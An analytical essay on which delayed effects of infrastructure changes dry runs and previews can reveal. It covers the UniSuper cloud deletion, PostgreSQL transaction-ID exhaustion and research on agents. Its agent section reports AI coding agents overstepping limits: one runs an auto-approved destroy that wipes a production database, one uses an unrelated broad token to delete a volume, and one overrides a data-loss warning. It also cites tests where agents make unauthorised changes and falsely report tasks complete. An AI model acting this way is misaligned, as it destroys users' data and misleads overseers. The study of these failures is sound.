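- A plan diff would have listed a new private cloud with the settings the operators had typed, and perhaps a placeholder for the term.
- A dependency query would have found nothing, because nothing ran on the private cloud yet. Some months later it could have found hundreds of virtual machines, but not the date on which they would all disappear.
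- A dry run that included the server's own defaulting could have shown the one-year term.

Even then, the preview would have prevented the deletion only under three conditions. It had to print values that the server fills in, the output had to describe what those values do, and somebody had to read the line as the deletion of a system that the customer wanted to keep. Here are three ways an imaginary preview could have shown the same setting:

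```
+ term = (known after apply)

+ term = "1 year"

+ term = "1 year"  # deletes this private cloud on 1 May 2024
```

The placeholder doesn't show the value. The bare "1 year" does, but cloud companies also give discounts to customers who commit to paying for a year, so an operator could easily take it for a billing term. The version with the comment is hard to misread, but the same setting would be acceptable for a trial system. To recognise the mistake, the operator would still have to know that this private cloud was for a pension fund leaving its data centres.

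The comment would also have been the hardest part to produce. A preview can print a forgotten default by running the code that sets it, but somebody has to know what the default does to explain it. At Google, that knowledge had apparently been lost or had never reached the operators. The plan for deleting an encryption key had a similar weakness, since it printed the waiting period but not the date.

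### Which previews print defaults

The previews described so far differ a good deal in how they treat a setting that the user leaves blank:

| Preview | What it prints for the blank setting |
| --- | --- |
| AWS permissions dry run | Nothing |
| `kubectl` client dry run | Nothing that only the server would fill in |
| `terraform plan` | The value if the plug-in sets it, or `(known after apply)` if the cloud does |
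| Kubernetes server-side dry run | The value, unless a controller sets it later |
| SQL insert that the engineer rolls back | The value, if the engineer reads the row before the rollback |

In PostgreSQL, an engineer can add `RETURNING *` to the insert to see every column of the new row, including an expiry date that the database calculated.

Because Terraform keeps a live value that the cloud chose, later plans don't show it either. If Terraform had managed UniSuper's private cloud, an engineer could have run a plan every day for a year without seeing the term.

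The engineer could have seen it with `terraform show`, which prints the values in the state file. It takes little effort to read an object back just after creating it and look for dates and durations, and this works with most tools. A similar check was probably possible at Google. After the deletion, the company went through the system's database and reviewed every private cloud by hand to make sure no others were at risk, which suggests the terms were on record.

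Google has since retired the internal tool and changed the behaviour that marked such private clouds for deletion. Customers now control this kind of setup themselves, and according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, they would get a warning before a deletion. Making the parameter compulsory would also have prevented the deletion, because the operators would have had to enter either a term or "none". A rule against blanks might also have stopped the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, which began with blank fields in a policy.

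### PostgreSQL's transaction counter

UniSuper's private cloud had an end date from the day Google created it. The timing of an accumulating effect instead depends on how fast something builds up. PostgreSQL's transaction counter is a good example because its limit is known exactly.

PostgreSQL gives a number to every transaction that writes data, and stores that number with each row the transaction inserts. A query uses these numbers to include rows from earlier transactions and leave out rows from later ones. The numbers have 32 bits, so the counter starts again after about 4.29 billion values. PostgreSQL therefore treats the numbers as a circle. From any point on it, about 2.15 billion numbers (2^31) count as the past and the other half as the future.

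If a row's transaction ID fell more than 2^31 transactions behind the current one, PostgreSQL would treat it as a future ID. The row would vanish from query results, though it was still on disk. Engineers call this transaction ID wraparound.

Autovacuum, a background process, prevents this by "freezing" old rows, which marks them as older than every current transaction. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the database by default forces freezing on any table whose oldest unfrozen transaction number is more than 200 million transactions old, even if autovacuum is off. If freezing still fails, PostgreSQL logs warnings once 100 million numbers remain. With fewer than 3 million left, it refuses new write transactions but still allows reads.

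The time until that refusal is the number of available transactions divided by the rate of writing. For 1,000 writing transactions a second:

(2,147,483,648 − 3,000,000) / 1,000 ≈ 2,144,484 seconds ≈ 24.8 days

Other rates give these results, if nothing freezes any rows in the meantime:

| Writing transactions per second | Time until PostgreSQL refuses writes | Time between the first warning and the refusal |
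| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.8 years | 112 days |
| 100 | 248 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 24.8 days | 27 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.5 days | 2.7 hours |

The busiest databases have the least time between a warning and a refusal. At 10,000 transactions a second, a warning at 2 a.m. is followed by a refusal before anyone comes to work.

The counter goes up by one for each transaction, however many rows it inserts. Suppose a nightly import inserts 5 million rows in a single transaction, and an engineer changes it to save each row separately so that one bad row doesn't undo the rest. The import now uses 5 million numbers a night instead of one. If freezing had stopped, the import alone would use up the supply in about 429 nights. `EXPLAIN` would show the same plan for the insert before and after the change.

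### Mandrill's 40-hour outage

Mandrill, Mailchimp's service for automated emails, reached the limit on 4 February 2019. According to Muntz's *What We Learned from the Recent Mandrill Outage*, engineers had noticed in November 2018 that the transaction numbers were climbing to about half their limit at busy times. They decided this wasn't an immediate threat and put a ticket for extra monitoring in the backlog.

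Mandrill divided its data among several databases, and one of them received more writes than the others. Autovacuum on that database either fell behind or failed; the engineers couldn't tell which. At 05:35 UTC the database stopped accepting writes. The engineers missed the first error message among unrelated errors and didn't start investigating until 11:58. They found the cause about an hour later.

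Freezing the old rows then looked likely to take days or weeks, and the highest estimate was 40 days. Meanwhile, failed jobs piled up on the application servers and used up their disk space, which was a second accumulating effect. Mandrill also deletes queued mail after 48 hours by default, which added a scheduled effect.

As that deadline approached, the engineers checked whether Mandrill could run without its two largest tables and then emptied them, which removed most of the rows that needed freezing. The outage lasted about 40 hours and 34 minutes, during which Mandrill sent only 80% of queued emails.

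### Why no single statement's preview can show the total

Each of Mandrill's writes added one to a count of more than two billion. The write that the database finally rejected was no different from the ones before it. If an engineer had previewed an earlier write and cancelled it, the rejection would have come one transaction later, which is a millisecond at 1,000 transactions a second.

`EXPLAIN` prints the same plan for an insert in two PostgreSQL databases with the same contents and statistics, even if one has just frozen its old rows and the other has fewer than 3 million transaction IDs left. The insert succeeds in the first but fails in the second. Rehearsing the insert and rolling it back would reveal the failure only once the database was already refusing writes. Until then, each rehearsal uses up a transaction ID.

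PostgreSQL could print the remaining count next to every plan. That would be useful, but the number would be the same for any statement, so an engineer can get it without a preview. To turn it into a date, the engineer would also need to know the combined write rate of every program that uses the database and whether autovacuum will keep up.

A single change can still remove the protection. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, was down for most of a US working day on 20 July 2015 because of the same limit. Sentry's *Transaction ID Wraparound in Postgres* says that the company had let tables get too old before forced freezing began, used only the default three autovacuum workers, and made them pause too long between pieces of work. A diff of those settings would have shown a few changed numbers. An engineer could have combined those with the write rate and table sizes to estimate roughly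 whether freezing would keep up. But the diff would not have shown the writes that filled the counter.

### Are these failures of monitoring?

An engineer could object that previews were never meant to catch such effects, and that somebody should have been watching the counter. For Mandrill this is largely right. The limit was known, and this read-only query returns the age of each database's oldest unfrozen number:

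```sql
SELECT datname, age(datfrozenxid) FROM pg_database;
```

AWS's *Determining if the tables in your database need vacuuming* suggests running such a query a few times a day to produce a metric. GitLab has an alert for this problem, with instructions for finding the old transactions that may be causing it. Mandrill had added its own alert by 22:40 on 5 February, half an hour after the outage ended.

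Monitoring works less well when people watch the wrong number. The billing company Metronome had four outages in May 2025 because of a related PostgreSQL limit. When several transactions lock the same row at once, PostgreSQL stores a list of them. Each transaction that joins creates a new, longer list, so *n* transactions can add 2 + 3 + … + *n* entries, or *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − 1. Ten transactions can add 54 entries, and a hundred can add 5,049. PostgreSQL had room for about 4 billion entries. Bytebase's *Postgres 19 Feature Preview* says tables with foreign keys are affected most, since many new rows can refer to the same existing one.

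PostgreSQL's emergency safeguard checked the age of the lists, but age is a poor guide to how much space remains, as the PostgreSQL developer Geoghegan points out in *vacuum_multixact_failsafe_age doesn't account for MultiXact member exhaustion*. An engineer who monitored only the ages could have missed the danger. Version 19 widens the counter for this space to 64 bits, and The Build's *MultiXact Members at 64 Bits* says this eliminates the limit. Ordinary transaction numbers still have 32 bits.

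The objection is weakest for UniSuper. After the audit, the fund planned to improve how it monitored its applications' health, which should help it inform members during an outage. But the private cloud could have passed every health check until the day the system deleted it, because its term didn't affect how it ran. A useful monitor would have had to list expiry dates, and UniSuper had no reason to think the private cloud had one. Google's operators left the parameter blank when they set up the private cloud, so a preview that showed and explained the default would have reached people who could still change it.

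## What happened when AI agents had previews or went without

An AI agent may run a command without anyone reading its preview, or it may choose a command that has no preview. Two accidents in early 2026 show how each can end with a deleted production database.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. On the night of 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the servers, network and database behind its course platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the platform's owner (Grigorev, 2026), describes the decisions that led to the deletion.

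Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS and put it in the same Terraform configuration as the course platform, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised keeping the two separate. A plan at this stage would have listed only additions for the new site, without showing that a single command could now delete both sites.

At about 10 p.m. Grigorev began deploying from a new computer, but the state file was still on the old one. Terraform therefore had no record of the live system, and its plan listed everything as new. The plan correctly reflected the empty record, and anyone who knew the course platform was already running could have seen from it that something was wrong. But Grigorev had let Claude run both `terraform plan` and `terraform apply`, and noticed the long list of new resources only once the apply was under way. When asked about the list, Claude correctly explained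 that Terraform was treating the infrastructure as if none of it existed. Grigorev cancelled the apply, which had already created some duplicate resources.

To remove the duplicates, Grigorev next told Claude to find them with AWS's command-line tool and leave everything else alone. That tool doesn't produce a plan diff, so the closest available preview was a read-only list of resources. Creation times would have distinguished that evening's duplicates from the older servers.

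Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the Terraform folder from the old computer, including the state file, and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. Replacing the file produced no preview and changed nothing in the cloud. An ordinary plan would probably have shown no deletions, because the configuration and the old state file both described the production system. Listing the state file's contents would have been more useful, because it would have shown that Terraform was managing production again.

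Claude then reported that it couldn't finish the cleanup with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created the duplicates. The command would have been reasonable with that evening's state file, but it ran with the old one and deleted the production system.

`terraform destroy` normally prints a plan and waits for somebody to type "yes", but Grigorev's timeline describes an auto-approved command. The plan would have listed the production database, roughly like this (the name is invented):

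```
  # aws_db_instance.courses will be destroyed
  - resource "aws_db_instance" "courses" {
      - delete_automated_backups = true -> null
      ...
    }
```

A hurried reader could still have missed the mistake. The duplicates and the production system came from the same configuration files, so a plan would have shown the same names for both. The length of the plan's list was a better clue, because the first apply had stopped before creating everything.

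The plan would not have listed the automated snapshots that AWS takes as nightly backups, because the state file has no entries for them. The only sign of them would probably have been `delete_automated_backups`, a setting in Terraform's AWS plug-in that is on by default. A destroy plan shows this setting with a minus sign and an arrow to `null`, which a reader could take to mean that AWS would stop deleting backups. The waiting period of an encryption key is just as easy to misread.

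Grigorev looked for the snapshots around 11 p.m. and found only a log entry recording that AWS had made one. AWS's support staff said the request had been to delete everything. They then found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see or restore himself, and they restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows.

Agents can no longer run Terraform commands on the platform, and Grigorev reads every plan before applying it. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and queries it. This test should reveal a missing or broken backup within a day, making it a better safeguard against losing the ability to recover data than any of the previews.

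### The PocketOS deletion

Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. A little over 30 hours later, the company's founder, Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

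According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. It found an access token in an unrelated file, where somebody had stored it for managing web domains, and sent Railway one request with the volume's identifier. The volume contained the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

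Railway had a preview, but not for the request the agent sent. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that its web dashboard collects changes into a diff for review and lets users undo a deletion for 48 hours. The API deleted volumes immediately, without confirmation. The agent could probably still have used a read-only query to find out which environment the volume belonged to.

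The two accounts differ on the backups. Crane wrote that they were in the same volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab later wrote that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported the recovery. According to Abdelwahab, the request also deleted the backup records, which made the backups look unavailable. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used. Before the recovery, PocketOS had to work from the old backup for more than a day and rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

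A diff that named only the volume might not have shown that its backups would be deleted too. Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but the agent hadn't read the documentation.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of the cause, because the language model wrote it afterwards and may have produced a plausible story that fits the record.

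Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours, which gives people time to notice and cancel them. The delay probably would not have helped the Railway customer whose database `prisma migrate diff` wiped three weeks later, because that command deleted tables inside a volume, not the volume itself.

### Did the agents ignore previews, or did people stop reading them?

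The agents were arguably to blame. Claude ran `terraform plan` and continued even though the plan treated an entire running system as missing. The agent that dropped 87 tables through Prisma had a data-loss warning in its context and passed the flag that overrides it. The PocketOS agent had been given written safety rules, although the one it quoted afterwards was about Git, a tool for managing versions of code.

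Grigorev instead blames the decision to delegate planning, applying and destroying to an agent, which removed the last check by a person. What happened that night supports this. Grigorev looked at Terraform's output once and quickly saw that something was wrong. Claude also gave good advice about keeping the projects separate and correctly explained the long list. The plan contained the necessary warning, and a person who knew the system would probably have acted on it.

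This explanation fits PocketOS less well, because Railway's API had never had a review to remove. Crane and Abdelwahab both describe a token with far more power than its job required. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit it, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating tokens made it too easy to choose the broadest kind.

Bringing back human review has drawbacks too. An agent can issue commands faster than a person can read plans, and many plans are full of changes that never happen. It therefore matters whether agents can use previews well themselves, and researchers have started to test this.

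### How often agents do more than people asked

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured what agents do without a preview. Its test, SABench, has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, a program compares the changes an agent made with a list of those the user had authorised. Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs:

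| Type of task | Example | Runs with an unauthorised change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous request | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when there are two | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Answer a customer's email that has a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Misleading target | Reply to the latest request, when a similar email came from somebody else | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a meeting that outside partners attend | 6.5% |

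Despite their name, the cascade tasks don't test follow-on effects. In the meeting example, the agent itself sends new invitations that nobody requested, during the same run. The 6.5% therefore doesn't measure how often agents overlook what other programs will do later.

The ambiguous tasks are closer to the PocketOS accident. Every model had instructions to ask a question when a request was unclear, but many guessed, and these tasks account for more than half of the runs with an unauthorised change. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall of the models tested, though stronger ones have come out since. It made unauthorised changes in 5.5% of its runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4, 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

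### Whether agents benefit from previews

The simplest preview is a label identifying the type of command. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (November 2026) added such labels to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool use. They ran each of its 128 functions in a simulator and compared the state before and after to see whether the function changed anything. Four annotators, two of them language models, then judged which changes were destructive. Adding the labels to the function descriptions made no measurable difference to any of the eight models tested.

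The leaderboard may be part of why agents act so readily. Its simulated user never answers questions, so a model that asks before deleting or paying for something fails that turn. In 322 of 734 turns in the main category, the reference solution takes a destructive action without asking. Kovalenko and Redchych had earlier trained a model to ask first, and it lost about 1.5 points on the leaderboard. When they added a user who answers, the models still rarely asked for permission. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive action, no model completed more than six with every such action confirmed.

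A simulator can show what a particular action would do, whereas a label is the same for every call to a function. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment where they could try actions without consequences. The tasks included playing games, finding a place in a house and moving objects with a robot arm. With the simulator, six of the nine models did worse on average, two did slightly better and one did the same.

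Some models rarely used the simulator, and using it often didn't help. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its average success rate rose from 47% to 48%. Llama 4 Maverick used it in nearly all tasks, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Agents often tested only the action they already favoured, misread the result or kept replanning without making progress. Requiring a simulation before every action made the results even worse. The previews were exact, so their quality can't explain the poor results. However, these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a game board is very different from a cloud account.

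The newest experiment is the closest to an agent that must pass a check before it acts. In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, had a language model forecast the consequences of an agent's next action. Agents worked without a forecast, with an optional one, or with a required one that could block the action and make the agent propose another. In a set of digital office tasks, they scored as follows out of 100:

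| Model | Safety: no forecast | Safety: optional | Safety: required | Task completion: no forecast → required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

Optional forecasts helped two models a little and hurt the other two. GPT-5.6-Terra asked for one in only a quarter of the office tasks, and never in the second set of tasks, which simulated household work. Required forecasts made all four models safer in the office tasks but used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). In the household tasks, the results were mixed.

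When Zhao and colleagues then replaced the content of the forecasts with irrelevant text, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score rose another 3.5 points, but its completion score fell 10.5. Inverting the forecasts raised safety to 90.1 and cut completion to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so part of the benefit of the required forecasts may come from interrupting the agent.

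Another test used a real dry run, which executed each proposed action in a separate copy of the system and reported what happened. Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Even when the dry run correctly reported the result of one action, the agent could still break a rule several actions later. This supports previews that can stop a command, as Terraform's approval prompt can, but gives little reason to expect accurate information alone to make an agent careful.

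### Models that predict what a command will do

When a tool has no dry run, a language model could predict the result instead. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to do this for a Linux terminal. Given the terminal's current state and the next keystrokes, it predicts the exact text that will appear on the screen. *MLE-World* (2026) does something similar for machine-learning experiments, predicting a program's output before anyone runs it. The prediction includes a separate field for the type of error, so the agent doesn't have to work out from the text whether the program would crash.

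These predictors could save agents from many failed commands, but they predict terminal output, which doesn't show delayed effects. If an agent deletes the definition of `Certificate` objects from a Kubernetes cluster, even a perfect prediction of the output won't include the websites whose certificates later expire. Training the model to match that output more closely wouldn't help.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) addresses later consequences directly. Its system asks a language model to describe an action's immediate result and long-term risks, then checks both against a set of safety rules. In one example, an agent cleans up logs and so makes a future audit impossible, much like the change to log retention. In a February 2026 test with an agent based on GPT-4o, the share of runs that followed the rules on tasks with long-term risks rose from 93.2% to 100%.

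This gain is smaller than it sounds. The percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, which makes the difference three tasks. A general safety instruction also produced a score of 100%, but the agent then finished almost none of its work. The tasks involved mistakes such as storing passwords as plain text, and another language model judged whether the agent had followed the rules. The experiment didn't simulate later consequences, such as someone stealing a password months afterward. It measured whether agents avoid actions that people already know are risky.

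Zhao and colleagues tested forecasts of risk up to six actions ahead. Several models missed many more of the risky cases beyond the first action, even where their overall accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can hide these misses. If 5 of 100 actions are risky, a model that labels every action safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones. The tests also measured how far ahead the forecasts went in actions rather than time. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of simulators for agents, likewise counts interactions. An agent may take six actions in a minute, whereas an expiry rule can delete a file after 30 days in which the agent does nothing.

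### Elapsed time and actions that finish late

An agent can also misjudge how old its information is. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, wrote 1,864 conversations, each with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. People said whether the agent should look up the answer again or rely on what it had found earlier. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement and scored each model by averaging two rates:

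score = ½ × (share of needed checks it made + share of unneeded checks it skipped)

A model that always checks again scores 100% on cases where it should and 0% on cases where it shouldn't, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the models scored about 50%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%. Extra training helped more than written instructions did, and newer models may do better. An agent that previews a change and then waits hours for a person to reply could rely on an outdated diff.

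Even a small change in the meantime can matter. Althoubi also tested 640 edits to code files, some of which located the change by line number. When the text had moved by one line, these edits corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error. Edits that quoted the text to replace failed visibly instead, much as a Prisma 8 migration stops when the version marker doesn't match.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, comes closest to testing delayed effects. The study ran nine models through 25,930 simulated episodes in which an agent posted messages, charged customers or deployed software. In some episodes, the service failed to respond although it had carried out the request. The strongest models checked before trying again and made duplicates in only 0.5% of these cases. But when the request was still on its way, they made duplicates in 56%. For example:

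1. At 12:00:00, an agent posts an announcement and gets a timeout.
2. At 12:00:10, it lists the recent posts and doesn't find the announcement.
3. At 12:00:15, it posts the announcement again.
4. At 12:01:30, the first request goes through, and the announcement appears twice.

At step 2, the agent would see the same empty list whether the first request was delayed or lost for good. Li proves that no amount of checking can tell the agent which happened unless it knows the longest time a request can take. If a request can take 90 seconds and the list of posts is 180 seconds out of date, the agent has to wait 270 seconds before it can trust the list. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour in each episode did worse than changing the service.

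The change lets the agent attach a unique key to each request, so the service carries out a repeated request only once. Offering keys for every type of action reduced duplicates from 28% of episodes to 4%. The study on verified tool calls had found that checking before a retry makes agents more reliable, but this holds only if the first request has finished. The agents also rarely noticed the duplicates. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported that they had completed the task.

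But Li's agents had no preview, and none of the other experiments tracked what happened after the agent had finished. No published test appears to give some agents a preview, withhold it from others and then count the delayed damage. Such a test would not be hard to build, since Li's sandbox already has a simulated clock and records every change. An experimenter could ask agents to tidy a storage bucket, show half of them a plan diff with the 30-day expiry rule, move the clock forward a month and count the missing files.

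## Which delayed effects no deliberation can detect

The table below compares what the previews contain, which is possible without an experiment on agents. "Shown" means that the later effect appears explicitly in the output. "Inferable" means that a reader who knows the technology could work it out from the output without another query, and "absent" means that they couldn't. The ratings are judgements about a typical change, so a particular change could rate better or worse.

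| Preview | Scheduled | Follow-on | Dormant | Accumulating | Lost recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `terraform plan` | Inferable | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inferable |
| `kubectl diff` | Inferable | Inferable | Inferable | Absent | Absent |
| `EXPLAIN` | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Migration previews | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Shown |
| Service maps | Absent | Inferable | Absent | Absent | Absent |
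| Lineage queries | Absent | Inferable | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The one "shown" rating is for the warnings that some migration tools print before a change destroys data. The "inferable" ratings mostly come from a number or a name in the output, such as an encryption key's 7-day wait, a lower memory limit or the name of a job that reads the altered column.

Previews show the change to stored state, but most don't show how other processes would react to it. The main exceptions are tools that compute the reaction, such as a network model that recalculates routes after a router fails. None of these previews show accumulating effects, because those depend on a total to which many other programs contribute.

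### Two systems that give the same answers

Better tools could turn some of the "absent" ratings into "shown", but a short argument suggests that they can't do so for every effect:

1. An agent's choice depends only on what it has observed, together with its training and instructions.
2. Two systems can give the same answers to every query the agent is able to make.
3. The same action can be harmless in one system and cause damage later in the other.
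4. The agent therefore chooses in the same way in both, and no amount of reasoning makes that choice right in both.

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) proves a general theorem behind this argument. In the paper, an agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation in which the agent would have the same information. The theorem states that an agent that obeys a rule of the form "act only if this condition holds" acts only when it knows that the condition holds. Suppose the agent acts without knowing this. Then the condition is false in some possible situation in which the agent has the same information. Since the agent's information determines its action, it acts in that situation too and breaks the rule.

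Moses gives the example of a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank, so it has to turn her away. An agent with a strict rule against causing delayed damage would likewise have to decline many harmless actions.

The proof assumes that the agent's information determines what it does. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this doesn't help. Suppose the agent acts with probability *p*, which has to be the same in both systems. It wrongly holds back in the harmless system with probability 1 − *p* and wrongly acts in the harmful one with probability *p*. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever *p* is.

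### Testing the premises on real cases

The PocketOS deletion fits the premise that choices depend on observations, since the agent would presumably have sent the same request if its guess about the staging environment had been right. But the agent could probably have checked that guess with a read-only query, so the argument is no excuse for the agent.

The two PostgreSQL databases with identical query plans are a similar case. `EXPLAIN` can't show which one is about to refuse writes, but a query for the age of each database's oldest transaction ID can.

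Li's delayed requests satisfy all the premises, because the agent sees the same empty list of posts whether its request was lost or is still on its way. If the agent knows the longest possible delay, it can still find out which is true by waiting that long.

Engineers could have found the fault in Google's release of 29 May 2025 by testing it with a policy that had blank fields. But they could not have predicted the outage, because no query that day could have revealed whether anyone would ever enter such a policy.

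The argument is sound, but it covers fewer cases than it might seem to. In most of the large accidents, including those at Cloudflare, Reddit, Mandrill and DataTalks.Club, somebody could have run a query or test that revealed the danger. Knowing which one to run was harder beforehand than it looks in hindsight. An engineer about to remove an old label could run thousands of searches and has no particular reason to think of the network's routing settings.

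### More questions, source code and experience

The agent should often keep asking questions, because each new answer can help it distinguish systems that looked alike before. But it has to stop at some point, and an answer can go out of date before the agent acts. HashiCorp therefore advises engineers to check the final plan again just before applying it, even if colleagues have reviewed an earlier one. Answers about the present also don't include decisions that nobody has made yet.

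An agent could also read the source code of the systems that will react to its action. In principle, that would reveal what a program does with a blank field or an expired term, but not whether anybody will leave the field blank. Cloud companies keep most of their code private, so a customer's agent usually can't read the relevant code.

An agent may know from experience that most storage buckets have no expiry rule and that most deletions in staging are harmless, but it can't tell from experience alone which ones are the exceptions. Suppose 2% of a company's buckets have an expiry rule that would delete a backup. An agent that always uploads without checking for a rule is right 98% of the time. That may be good enough for a temporary file, but the agent still loses every backup it uploads to the other 2% of buckets.

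Experience helps least with rare events. Google Cloud says that nothing like the UniSuper deletion had happened there before, so its operators could not have learned from a past case that the blank parameter was dangerous.

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) account for this limit when they score agents. In their test, an agent remembers facts from earlier sessions, but some of those facts may no longer be true. Before its first check, the agent sees the same information whether or not a crucial fact has changed. They therefore compare its decisions with those of a planner that has the same information, because a comparison with the hidden truth would also penalise the agent for things it couldn't have known.

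### Why an agent may lack a fact

An agent can be missing the decisive fact for several reasons, and only one of them is a limit on deliberation as such:

- *The fact doesn't exist yet.* On 29 May, nobody had written the policy that would crash Google's software. The same is true of next month's traffic, a future fire in a data centre and anything another person has yet to decide.
- *Nobody asked.* In Jain's database test, the catalog already recorded that deleting four rows would cascade to another table.
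- *The agent lacks permission.* A lineage search leaves out projects that the caller can't see. Permissions also hid good news from Grigorev, whose surviving snapshot was visible only to AWS's staff.
- *Finding out costs too much.* Reddit could have rehearsed its upgrade on an exact copy of its oldest cluster, but it would have had to build and maintain that copy.

Even facts that don't exist yet can be partly predicted. Traffic usually follows a weekly pattern, so GitHub could have expected its long migration to run into the Monday peak, though it couldn't have known exactly how high the load would be. Such a forecast gives only a probability, so the agent still has to decide how much risk to accept.

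### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, concerns properties of what a program does rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property. This might seem to make detecting delayed effects hopeless.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete the customer table. Suppose one could. For any program P that can't touch the table itself, one could write a new program that runs P to the end and then deletes the table. The new program deletes the table if and only if P finishes, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in general.

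The theorem is weaker in practice than this makes it sound:

- It concerns a method that works for every program. Engineers can still analyse particular ones, and the code that gives a blank field a one-year term may be only a few lines long.
- It concerns what a program *ever* does. Whether a program deletes the table within its next million steps is a different question, which an engineer can answer by running a copy for a million steps with the same inputs.
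- It doesn't apply to languages that are too limited to express arbitrary programs. Storage expiry rules and many router settings are of this kind, which helps explain why network models work so well.
- It allows a checker that makes mistakes in only one direction. SQLMesh can call a harmless edit "breaking" and recompute more tables than necessary.

None of the accidents so far happened because someone faced a question that computers can't answer. Rice's theorem also assumes that the checker has the whole program, but the agents and engineers in these accidents were missing a setting, a record or an event.

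### The ramification problem

AI researchers encountered the problem of indirect effects long before language models. In classical AI planning, a program chooses actions from a list that describes what each one changes. The entry for "delete customer 7" might record that customer 7 no longer exists. The ramification problem is how to derive everything else that changes as a result, without listing every action's indirect effects by hand.

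To predict the effects of a deletion, a planner needs rules about what causes what, as well as general rules about the world such as "every order belongs to an existing customer". When the planner deletes customer 7, it finds that three orders now break the general rule, but that rule doesn't determine what happens to them. For a foreign key, the causal rule is in the database catalog.

Many live systems have no such catalog. At Reddit, only a piece of text in the routing settings linked a machine's label to the network. Indirect effects, such as an expired certificate, may also come months after the action. A planner that updates its world state once per action would have to model those delays too.

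*ActionReasoningBench* (2024) tested how well language models reason about actions, including their indirect effects. GPT-4o answered none of the questions about indirect effects correctly, and o1-preview answered 18.4% correctly. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would probably do much better when given the rules. But stronger reasoning doesn't supply a rule the model has never seen, which was the problem at Reddit.

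### Four groups of delayed effect

For somebody deciding how to prepare a change, it is more useful to sort delayed effects by what it would take to find them than by what sets them off. The narrow kind of deliberation uses only what is already in the agent's context, while the wide kind includes queries and previews:

| What it takes to find the effect | Example | Narrow deliberation | Wide deliberation |
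| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading existing output | A plan that deletes an encryption key after 7 days | Yes, if the output is in the context | Yes |
| Asking a better question | A delete that cascades to 100,000 rows in another table | Only a general suspicion | Yes, with the right permissions |
| Running a copy with its clock advanced | A monthly job that fails on the new data | Only a general suspicion | Only if somebody has built the copy |
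| Nothing available before the act | A policy that somebody writes two weeks later | No | No |

Which delayed effects deliberation can detect depends on the tools. A tool that explained its defaults would have shown the UniSuper deletion date in its output. If the one-year term had existed only as a rule in the code, the operators might have had to run a test copy with its clock set a year ahead to discover it.

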